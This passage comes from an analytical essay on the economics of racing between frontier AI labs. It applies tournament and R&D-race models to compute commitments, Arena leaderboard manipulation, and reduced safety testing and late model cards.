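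### Why investors might reasonably care about a lead

Even a brief lead can be valuable if customers stay after it ends. Suppose a lab leads for three months and wins 100 customers who each pay $1 million a year. If they all leave as soon as a rival overtakes it, the lab earns about $25 million from them. If 80% of them renew each year, it eventually earns about $500 million. An investor who responds to a brief lead may therefore be forecasting revenue sensibly.

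An analyst quoted by Morningstar argues that Anthropic needs to win companies quickly and become so embedded in their work that switching is costly. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention rate is about 900%, meaning that a given group of customers came to spend about nine times as much as before. Total revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier. If both figures cover the same period, nearly two-thirds of the revenue came from customers Anthropic already had.

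Such loyalty also limits what a lab can gain by taking the lead, because its rivals' customers are reluctant to leave. The new business it can win is mainly from companies that haven't yet settled on a supplier. But loyalty may be weaker than the retention figure suggests, since 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who paid by usage and can move much of their work elsewhere without cancelling anything.

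If the customers a lab wins while it leads stay after it falls behind, labs have a reason to compete for first place whether or not investors chase rankings. Even a lab funded entirely from its own profits would have this reason.

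## What does theory predict for AI labs?

Investors, researchers or customers may reward a lab for coming first. The gap between the winner's reward and that of the labs just behind it affects a lab's choice of strategy more than the source of the reward does.

In an invented example, a lab can develop its next model carefully, which makes the company worth 100 for certain, or it can rush. Rushing has three possible results:

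| Result of rushing | Chance | Value of the lab | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 40% | 300 | 0 |
| A lower place | 55% | 80 | 0 |
| A serious accident | 5% | 0 | 2,000 |
| Average | | 164 | 100 |

A lab that looks only at its own value will rush, because rushing is worth 164 to it and care is worth 100. But after we subtract the average harm to outsiders, rushing is worth only 64, so care would be better overall.

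If first place were worth 120 instead of 300, rushing would be worth 92 to the lab, so the lab would choose care. The lab prefers rushing when first place is worth more than 140. Rushing is better for everyone taken together only if first place is worth more than 390. That threshold is even higher if some of the prize comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from a rival, because the rival's loss then cancels part of the lab's gain.

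The lab also has little reason to make rushing safer. Suppose a safeguard would prevent the accident, so that the lab finished in a lower place instead. Rushing would then be worth 168 to the lab, 4 more than without it, so the lab would pay at most 4 for a safeguard that spares outsiders an average loss of 100.

What rivals do matters too. Go back to a first prize of 120, and suppose that a rushing rival takes so many customers that a careful lab is worth only 60. The rival also lowers the lab's own chance of first place from 40% to 30% if the lab rushes. The lab's value is then:

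| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 100 | 60 |
| Lab rushes | 92 | 88 |

Each of two such labs will be careful if it expects the other to be careful, and will rush if it expects the other to rush. Both may therefore rush, although both would be better off if neither did. If the first prize were 300, each would rush whatever it expected the other to do.

### How labs differ from funds

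In Chen and colleagues' fund tournament, a leader with two rivals tied behind it should lock in its lead only if that lead is more than about half the standard deviation of a rival's result over the remaining time.

When one AI lab took first place from another on Epoch's index, the median margin was two points. Nobody has measured how unpredictable the labs' progress is, but suppose the standard deviation of each lab's score is eight points over a year, and therefore four points over three months. A two-point lead is then half a standard deviation if the race ends in three months, and a quarter if it ends in a year. The leader would be close to break-even on taking risks in the three-month race, and should keep taking them in the year-long one. The longer race seems the better comparison, since the AI race has no fixed end date.

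Chen and colleagues also assumed that all managers are equally able. Labs probably aren't, because some have better researchers or more chips, and these advantages can last for years. A lab that improves faster than its rivals can expect a lead even if it doesn't have one yet. If it is a points ahead now and expects to gain d points a year on its rivals, its expected lead after T years, measured in standard deviations, is:

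(a + dT) / (σ√T)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a rival's score over one year. The table uses the same eight points.

| Time left | Two points ahead, equal skill | Level now, gaining four points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One year | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Four years | 0.13 | 1.00 |

In a longer race, a head start matters less and skill matters more. A lab that is confident it is better than its rivals should therefore avoid big gambles and rely on its skill to win a long race. But only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have taken the lead since early 2024, and none has kept it for long. This suggests they are clearly stronger than other labs but not very different from each other, so none of the three has much reason to be confident of beating the other two.

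Because there are few strong labs, locking in a lead is more attractive. When only two labs are seriously competing for first place, even a small lead may be worth protecting. With three months left, a leader two points ahead of both its rivals wins about 48% of the time whether it gambles or plays safe. If one of those rivals is seven points behind instead, the leader wins 66% of the time by playing safe and 61% by gambling.

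Locking in a lead is harder for a lab than for a fund, though, because a fund manager can hold cash, while a lab that stopped improving its models would lose a two-point lead in about seven weeks. A lab can only reduce its risk by choosing familiar research methods over untried ones, and this may not make anyone safer. A two-month safety test before each release would use up the whole lead, so a leading lab might avoid technical gambles and still want to shorten its testing.

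### When firms choose how risky their research is

Some economic models of research have no year-end. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, studied an endless race in which each player chooses between steady and erratic progress. Under certain conditions, the leader chooses steady progress and the player behind chooses erratic progress. Cabral compares this to the idea in sport that whoever is behind has nothing to lose.

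*Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) extends the idea to two players who can change strategy at any moment. Their choices affect how much the gap between them varies, but not which way it moves on average. Each player receives a continuous income that rises with their lead, up to a limit. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. The paper also gives a condition under which both players take risks when neither is far ahead, so one of them soon becomes dominant.

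The limits on income explain much of this. A lab far ahead can't earn much more by extending its lead, but it could lose a lot if the lead shrank. A lab far behind can't lose much more by falling further back, but it could gain a lot by catching up. The next table gives invented yearly profits, in billions of dollars, for a lab that can either keep its present lead or deficit or take a gamble with equal chances of gaining or losing two points. Profits are $9 billion for a lab six points behind and $48 billion for one eight points ahead.

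| Present margin | Profit if the margin stays the same | Average profit after the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points behind | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 points behind | 12 | 13 |
| Level | 16 | 18 |
| 2 points ahead | 24 | 28 |
| 4 points ahead | 40 | 35 |
| 6 points ahead | 46 | 44 |

In this example, a lab gambles until its lead reaches somewhere between two and four points. Two labs that are level earn a combined profit of only 32, perhaps because they cut prices to win each other's customers. Together they would earn 50 if one were four points ahead, so both gamble. If real profits followed this pattern, most of the leads on Epoch's index would be too small to make the leader cautious. The example doesn't assume that investors chase rankings, because ordinary profits give the labs the same reason to gamble.

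A lab that is behind may also choose different research from the leader. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, Cabral (2000) found that the player behind picks a less promising path so that its results can differ from the leader's. Suppose the leader's method has a 60% chance of working and an unrelated one has a 40% chance. If the lab behind copies the leader, both succeed or both fail, and the gap stays the same. If it tries the other method, it has a 16% chance of succeeding where the leader fails, but a 36% chance of failing where the leader succeeds. The other method gives it a chance to catch up, but on average it falls further behind.

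This kind of gamble may be good for society. The chance that at least one lab succeeds is 60% if both use the leader's method and 76% if they use different ones. Whether the gamble puts outsiders in more danger depends on the methods and on how well the labs test the results.

### Bigger prizes and earlier breakthroughs

Cabral and Anderson's players can't change their average progress. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) uses a more general model, in which competitors can choose any spread of possible results, but better results take more resources. In this model, giving the winner more of a fixed prize fund makes performance better on average but also riskier.

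A simple case shows where the extra risk comes from. Three labs compete for $90 billion in prizes, and each $1 billion a lab spends buys one point of performance. In equilibrium, the labs vary their spending unpredictably, because a rival that knew a lab's budget could outspend it. The table compares two ways of dividing the prizes.

| Prizes for first, second and third place | Range of performance | Average | Standard deviation |
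|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion, $30 billion, nothing | 0 to 60 | 30 | 17 |
| $90 billion, nothing, nothing | 0 to 90 | 30 | 27 |

When the winner takes everything, a lab that spends a moderate amount and comes second gets nothing for it. Theory therefore predicts that labs will more often spend very little, and will sometimes spend enough to beat almost any rival.

The average stays the same here because every point of performance costs the same. Whitmeyer assumes that each further point costs no more than the one before, and the average rises if points get cheaper. That assumption probably doesn't hold for AI, where further gains tend to need much more computing. If performance grew only with the square root of spending, the winner-take-all prize would lower average performance by about 8% and still widen the spread of results by half. So the prediction of riskier results seems more likely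 to apply to AI labs than the prediction of better ones.

Whitmeyer also studied a race to a breakthrough in which the first firm wins the whole prize. Breakthroughs tend to come earlier than they would if a planner chose one strategy to maximise the firms' joint payoff, because a firm that beats its rival by a day gains everything, although the discovery arrives only a day sooner. In this model, the firms spend too much on research, but their speed harms nobody else. If it also endangered outsiders, the case for slowing down would be stronger.

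### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI, which it assumes will be extremely powerful. Each team can improve its chance of finishing first by taking fewer safety precautions. In the model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams and more enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill in building the AI.

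*Racing to the precipice* reports a surprising result: the danger can also rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Suppose each of two teams can spend up to ten weeks on safety, and one team would finish two weeks earlier if neither spent any. If both know this, and the slower team skips its safety work, the faster team can spend almost two weeks on safety and still win. If neither knows who is faster, an extra week of safety work only slightly lowers a team's chance of winning, so both may choose to do more of it. Public benchmarks give AI labs this kind of information, and the leading labs are close in capability.

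*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace, because neither can easily tell whether the other is also holding back. Information about who is ahead may therefore encourage racing when labs compete, but help them when they are trying to slow down together.

### How much faster might racing labs go?

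In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan tries to quantify a race between three labs. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

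If all three labs use half of their computing power for research, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Halving the research share to 25% lengthens the period only to about 22 months, because the labs' computing power doubles every six months. Delay usually makes the labs safer, since they learn more about safety before they build the most dangerous models. A year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds.

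The payoff to each lab is:

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ)

H is the total danger from all three labs, and e^(−H) is the chance that no catastrophe happens. A catastrophe caused by any lab makes all of them worthless. T is the number of months the lab takes to finish, and r is the share of value it loses each month, 0.25%. B is what a surviving lab is worth without the prize, Π is the prize, and p is the lab's chance of winning it. The prize is commercial leadership, which Gan assumes is half of the industry's value.

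Now suppose one lab considers taking a month longer while the other two do not. Waiting would reduce its payoff by 0.25%, and the lower chance of winning the prize would reduce it by another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%. The lab would get only a third of the benefit it would get if all three labs slowed down, because the danger from the other two would stay the same. It will therefore delay only if a month of delay by all three labs would reduce H by at least three times 2.75%, or about 0.083.

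If a common rule made all three labs delay together, none would fall behind the others, and they would get the full reduction in danger. A month's delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced H by just 0.0025. Each further month brings a smaller benefit, so labs racing without the rule would stop delaying long before the point the rule would require.

Gan also calculated what would happen if only one of the two reasons for racing were present. The 37-month figure in the table comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival times.

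| Situation | Computing used for research | Length | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs compete for the prize, but each counts all the danger it causes | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab counts only a third of the danger it causes | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest depends on which problem we remove first. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, a reduction of 69 percentage points. If we remove the contest first, the chance falls to 12%, so the contest accounts for 91% of the reduction. If we first make each lab count all the danger it causes, the chance falls to 33%. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6%, so the contest accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%.

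The answers differ because the effects of the two problems multiply. If a lab counts only a third of the danger it causes, every reason to hurry, including the prize, weighs three times as much relative to that danger.

These percentages depend on an assumption about how strong the contest is. Gan assumed that racing labs would use 50% of their computing for research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. In the fitted model, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time. If finishing early helped half as much, racing labs would use 8% of their computing for research, take 29 months and have a 49% chance of catastrophe. If it helped twice as much, they would use all the computing the model allows, take under 15 months and have an 81% chance of catastrophe.

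The contest also explains less of the extra risk when AI is less dangerous. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%. The contest then accounted for 69% of the extra risk when removed first and 20% when removed second, an average of 44%. Below about 12%, impatience and ignoring the danger to other labs are enough, without a contest, to make labs race at least as fast as Gan assumed. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of only 5% to 10%, but those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, so they should be lower than the figure in the model.

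Labs race faster when they have more rivals. In Gan's model, two labs use 11% of their computing for research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%, while four labs use the maximum and the chance is 81%. This assumes that the danger at a given research share doesn't grow with the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may do less research as more join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five labs. The fund managers in Chen and colleagues' model and the AI teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also take more risks when they have more rivals, so this prediction doesn't depend on one model's assumptions.

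One lab can't reduce the risk much by slowing down alone. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. More safety work also helps less than we might expect, because racing labs respond by raising their research share. If every lab used 25% of its computing for safety, they would raise it to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. For this reason, Gan doesn't expect the safety audits in the White House Accord of September 2026 to slow the race.

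If all the labs published every research finding immediately, they would slow to the pace the common rule would set. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all three equally, so each would consider the whole danger when choosing its pace. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings private, and their foreign competitors would read whatever they published.

Gan's model leaves out the main features of the argument about investors. In the model, a lab's computing power grows at the same rate whether it is first or last, so being ahead doesn't help it raise money for more chips. If it did, an early lead could grow by itself, and labs might race even harder near the start. The model's labs also know exactly when they will finish, so they can't gamble on an uncertain method. The model therefore gives a reason to expect labs to accept more harm to others, but not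 to expect a wider spread of outcomes.

### How people behaved in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how 338 online participants behaved in a much simpler race. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had advanced furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything they had earned in the race. No player could earn more than 2.4 points in a single round, so the final prize mattered far more than the points earned along the way.

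The rules made a small lead very valuable. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who makes one Unsafe move wins the whole prize. The chance of a setback depends on the share of moves that are Unsafe, so with one Unsafe move in nine it would be only 10%, even under the 90% ceiling. That player would earn about 99 points on average.

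This may help explain why neither preregistered prediction came true. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both the 60% and the 90% ceilings. Under a 10% ceiling, which the researchers added later, they chose it 64% of the time. The difference between this group and each of the others is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

In the exploratory analysis, players who had just played Safe also had about 1.8 times the odds of playing Unsafe next if their rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. This fits the example of two labs that each rush if they expect the other to. But the effect was smaller and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057) in a model that accounted for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe in general.

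The evidence for locking in is more mixed. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. After a player's own Unsafe move, being further ahead no longer had this effect, and the estimate was a slight increase in the odds. Players who got ahead by playing Unsafe may have seen no reason to stop, or they may have been people who preferred Unsafe anyway. In Chen and colleagues' model, by contrast, a leader with only one rival always plays safe.

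The players also saw every move their rival made. AI labs can see each other's new models and benchmark scores, but usually not how much testing a rival did or which safety work it skipped. A lab that wrongly assumes its rivals are skipping safety work could start skipping its own.

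## Have labs made larger bets or manipulated the rankings?

If labs are making larger bets to stay ahead, their contracts for computing power are the easiest place to see it. These contracts commit a lab to years of payments before it knows how many customers it will have, and they are too large to hide. A lab can also bet on an untried research method, but outsiders might not notice.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

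Estimates of Anthropic's compute commitments based on its October prospectus range from about $530 billion to $800 billion, mostly because they count different contracts. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion of signed deals to at least $125 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and up to $750 billion with chip leases. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed but that hadn't yet begun. Adding those leases to Kahn's $475 billion makes $796 billion, which is probably the source of the $800 billion estimates.

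Anthropic then published its own totals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing of 2 November put all purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion. Some of the increase came from new commitments, since the commitment to Google's cloud had grown by almost $7 billion in a week. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

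That is about 13 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but the payments continue until 2045. The table, calculated from EconoTimes' figures, shows when they are due.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449 billion | $30 billion |

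Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that rate until the end of 2030, and its other costs stayed at the second quarter's level of about $20 billion a year, Anthropic would spend roughly $250 billion more than it took in. That is about as much cash as it has. It held $131.7 billion in June. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion by going public in November, and EconoTimes puts a separate private share sale at $26 billion. If revenue fell by half instead, the money would run out in 2029.

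So Anthropic could survive several years without growth if it signed no more contracts. The bet is smaller than the headline total suggests, but still large. Anthropic's customers have made few promises in return, and the company says in its prospectus, as quoted by Kahn, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If the forecasts are sound, demand has about a one in ten chance of falling below the plan. But Anthropic has signed some of its largest contracts since then, including up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX between May and October 2026, so his description may no longer apply.

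### Why a cautious company might sign anyway

Long computing contracts are cheaper than short ones. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it says cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. This was one of the main reasons its $974 million profit in the second quarter became a $567 million operating loss.

In an invented example, a lab earns $2 for each unit of computing it sells. It can commit to 100 units at $1 each, or rent what it needs at $1.50. Demand is equally likely to be 100 units or 40.

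| Choice | Profit if demand is high | Profit if demand is low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long contract | $100 | -$20 | $40 |
| Rent as needed | $50 | $20 | $35 |

The long contract has a much wider spread of outcomes but also a higher average, so a company with no rivals might well choose it. To attribute these contracts to the tournament, we would need to show that labs commit to more computing than expected demand justifies, and nobody outside the labs has the forecasts needed to check this.

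Rivalry does give labs a reason to build more capacity. Amodei has also said that customers may go to competitors if Anthropic runs short. Some of the business a lab gains by having enough computing therefore comes from other labs, so together they may build more than the industry needs.

### Who loses if demand disappoints

Shareholders would lose money first if a bet failed. At the valuations of $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion that followed Anthropic's listing, they have more at stake than all the suppliers combined, so they currently have little reason to favour a reckless bet on the grounds that someone else would bear the loss. That could change if the share price collapsed, because the owners of a nearly worthless company have little left to lose and a gamble might save it.

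The suppliers would lose money next. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity as they deliver it, whether or not Anthropic uses it. If Anthropic ran out of money, they might collect little of what it still owed. Other companies own most of the buildings and chips Anthropic uses, so it spent just $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. If it stopped paying, those companies would have to find new customers, perhaps when few labs wanted more computing.

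Only a small part of the $900.9 billion is debt in the ordinary sense, since most of it is payment for services that Anthropic hasn't yet received. There is some borrowing behind it, though:

- **Broadcom's notes.** Broadcom, which supplies chips designed with Google, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay its chip rent. The interest is 9%, and it is added to the loan instead of paid in cash, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.
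- **Lenders who finance the chips.** Cape Fear Advisors count about $35 billion of debt on chips leased to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, so Broadcom would bear most of the loss if the rent stopped. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of about the same size as "off-balance-sheet", meaning that it doesn't appear among Anthropic's own debts.

Huxiu put Anthropic's total liabilities in June at $117.5 billion, but this isn't a good measure of its debt either. Much of the total probably comes from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. The notes rose in value as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accountants recorded the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz regards the notes as already converted in practice.

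Google may also tie $30 billion of its future funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic would then receive the money if it did well, but could lose it when it needed it most. This would widen the spread of outcomes further, but the funding would depend on revenue, not benchmark scores.

### Do labs that are behind bet more?

OpenAI's commitments looked even larger relative to its income. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. The commitments average $175 billion of computing a year, almost nine times that revenue. Cape Fear Advisors put OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 at $20.92 billion, so the company could meet these commitments only with rapid growth or a lot of outside money. The total was apparently flexible,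 since by February 2026 OpenAI was reportedly telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030.

OpenAI had led Epoch's index since April 2025 when it arranged most of these deals that autumn, so it wasn't avoiding risk to protect its lead. This is consistent with the tournament models, which imply that leads as small as those between AI labs are rarely worth protecting. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that every lab expected demand for AI to grow and bought computing power to meet it.

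Meta has trailed on the index throughout, so it is the obvious lab to check for a gamble. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. Two months later, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI lab. It also began its expensive hiring campaign. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was a greater risk.

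However, Meta's spending on data centres was rising anyway. In January 2025, before Llama 4 came out, it had forecast capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for the year, compared with $39 billion in 2024. It ended up spending $72 billion, so most of the increase was already in the plan. Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose models were much closer to the top, expanded even faster the next year:

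| Company | Capital spending in 2025 | Forecast for 2026, made early that year | Growth | Forecast as a share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $72 billion | $115–135 billion | 73% | 62% |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $175–185 billion | 97% | 45% |

The last two columns use the midpoint of each forecast. Meta was betting more relative to its size, but Alphabet was increasing its bet faster. Part of Alphabet's spending goes on computing that it rents to other companies, including Anthropic, so the two companies' bets aren't fully comparable.

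Without a tournament, Meta would still have had reasons to spend on AI. Better AI helps it choose which posts and advertisements to show, and its advertising profits could pay for the data centres. But it might not have paid so much for Wang and a few dozen researchers, or done it so soon after a failure. Those decisions look like an attempt to catch up. But Meta's investors didn't seem to be encouraging it. In October 2025, its shares fell by 11% the day after it said that spending would grow even faster in 2026. It had also announced a large one-off tax charge, so the spending plans may not explain the whole fall. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so he could keep spending without other investors' support.

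SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic that its own lab, xAI, could have used to catch up. xAI competes with Anthropic and has never led Epoch's index, and the theory doesn't predict this choice for a lab that is behind. Augment cites an earlier version of the contract, which was worth $1.25 billion a month. The arrangement gives SpaceX a fairly steady income but strengthens a rival. Building so much capacity may have been a gamble, but renting it out reduces the risk.

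### OpenAI's "code red"

Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on Epoch's index in November 2025. About two weeks later, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red". The memo soon leaked. He wanted staff to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and to put off other projects, such as advertising and AI agents for shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and regained first place on the index that month.

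The memo shows that OpenAI's managers watched their rivals closely and reacted within days, but it is weaker evidence that they gambled. A company might postpone side projects and improve its main product to reduce its risk, and the model released ten days after the memo must have been nearly finished already. ChatGPT was also OpenAI's largest source of revenue, and any company would respond to a threat to its best-selling product, whether or not investors cared about rankings. The haste could still have harmed others if it shortened safety testing, but that would not mean OpenAI had made a larger bet.

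### Betting on AI that does the research

Compute contracts are partly a means to a more ambitious bet. Anthropic says in its prospectus, quoted by Forlini, that its ability to build frontier models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Mowshowitz reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", the phrase that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses for a future in which AI agents can build and train new models themselves.

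If this worked for one lab first, its progress could speed up while its rivals' did not, and a seven-week lead might grow to years. If it failed, the lab would have spent billions of dollars on computing for experiments that produced little. The range of possible results is therefore much wider than for an ordinary new model.

Anthropic apparently thinks success may be near. Rijo reports that the November amendment said the company might "imminently" meet its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

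This bet also threatens people outside the company. *When AI builds itself* says that full self-improvement might make humans more likely to lose control of AI systems. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, the prospectus warns that models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place.

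A lab without competitors would still want to automate its research, because researchers are expensive and AI can work all night, but it could wait until it understood the dangers better. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as believing that it can't wait, because it would lose to its rivals. That motive comes from racing, but Anthropic would be racing for the lead itself and the profits that come with it. The motive would therefore remain if investors stopped valuing the rankings but still valued those profits.

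### Testing many models and publishing the best score

Manipulating a leaderboard costs far less than building a data centre. On Arena, a lab can do it by entering several versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result.

This can raise a score even if none of the versions is better than the others. Arena estimates scores from a limited number of votes, so every score is partly luck. Suppose each version deserves 1,300 points, and luck moves its measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The more versions a lab tests, the luckier the best one will be:

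| Versions tested | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 1,306 |
| 10 | 1,315 |
| 27 | 1,320 |

On Arena's scale, a model rated 15 points above a rival should win about 52% of votes against it. Users would hardly notice such a difference, but it could decide which of two close competitors ranks first.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) analysed about two million Arena contests from January 2024 to April 2025, and identified some of the anonymous models by asking them who had made them. It found that Arena let a small group of companies test many versions of their models in private and choose which score to submit. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries, and Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

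The researchers also simulated the practice and found that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. They entered several versions of their own models on the real site, where even a few entries produced large gains, including when the models were identical or nearly identical.

The best of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the 100-point gain implies that the versions' scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Luck alone would rarely produce so wide a spread once each version had received thousands of votes, so some of the gain would have to come from real differences in how much users liked the versions. A lab that releases the version users prefer has improved its product in at least one respect. Only the part of the gain that comes from luck misleads people, and new votes after the release would gradually remove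 it.

Labs also get data from private tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's contests, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received less than a third. A lab can train its model on these conversations to match what Arena's users like. This produces a lasting rise in the model's score, even if the model gets no better at other tasks.

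Arena rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit more models. It also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense, because the public couldn't try them. It agreed to revise how it chooses which models to show users. This reply answers the complaint about secrecy better than the statistical one, since a public policy can still inflate scores. And if all labs may test as many versions as they like, the richest can afford to test the most.

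Meta went further with Llama 4. It advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for its Maverick model, enough for second place, but the score belonged to an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. Arena later ranked the version that Meta released to developers around 32nd. It said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers themselves, and changed its policies to prevent similar confusion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

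Like fund managers' last-minute share purchases, Meta's manipulation of the ranking is hard to explain unless a good ranking was valuable. It is better evidence that labs respond to rankings than any of the compute contracts. But Meta paid for its AI work from advertising, so it was probably trying to win over developers or protect the team's reputation more than to attract investors. The manipulation also failed within days. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved, and the costly rebuilding of Meta's AI lab followed. In this case, manipulating the ranking didn't replace the larger bet for long, and may have helped cause it.

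## Have labs cut safety work to keep up?

Meta's inflated leaderboard score misled developers, but it probably put nobody in danger. A lab that cuts safety work to save time may harm people outside the company. The best-known report of a lab doing this is about how long OpenAI tests its models before release.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers much less time to check new models for dangerous abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes a cut from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but by 2025 sometimes had less than a week. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

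By then, labs lost much more ground if they waited six months to release a model. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch's index, a six-month delay leaves a model about seven points behind the field, more than three times the usual margin when one lab overtakes another. A week's delay for testing leaves it about 0.3 points behind. GPT-4 had no close rival, so OpenAI could test it for six months and still lead.

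OpenAI gave a different reason for changing how it tests. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published within days of the newspaper's report, says OpenAI now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The company says it therefore built automated tests that could keep up, and that experts would still carry out "deep dives".

This is a reasonable answer for small updates. A lab that has tested a model for months doesn't need to start again after changing the model's tone, and a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But automated tests look for dangers that somebody has already thought of, so they would help less in finding the kind of ability that GPT-4's testers took two months to notice. Without a record of the hours people and machines put into testing each model, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did less testing overall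 or just did it faster.

### Late safety documents

Labs usually publish a "system card" or "model card" with each important model, describing the tests they ran and the dangers they found. Several models came out without one in 2025:

- **Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google released it in March, when it took first place on Epoch's index, and published the card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model's safety.
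- **GPT-4.1.** OpenAI released it in April without a card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model.
- **Grok 4.** xAI released it in July and published the card about six weeks later.

Because the model card came late, the public was using the model before outsiders could read what Google had found, though the delay doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests. From the day of the release, Google also got the attention that comes with first place, whether or not it called the model experimental.

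### Promises that depend on rivals

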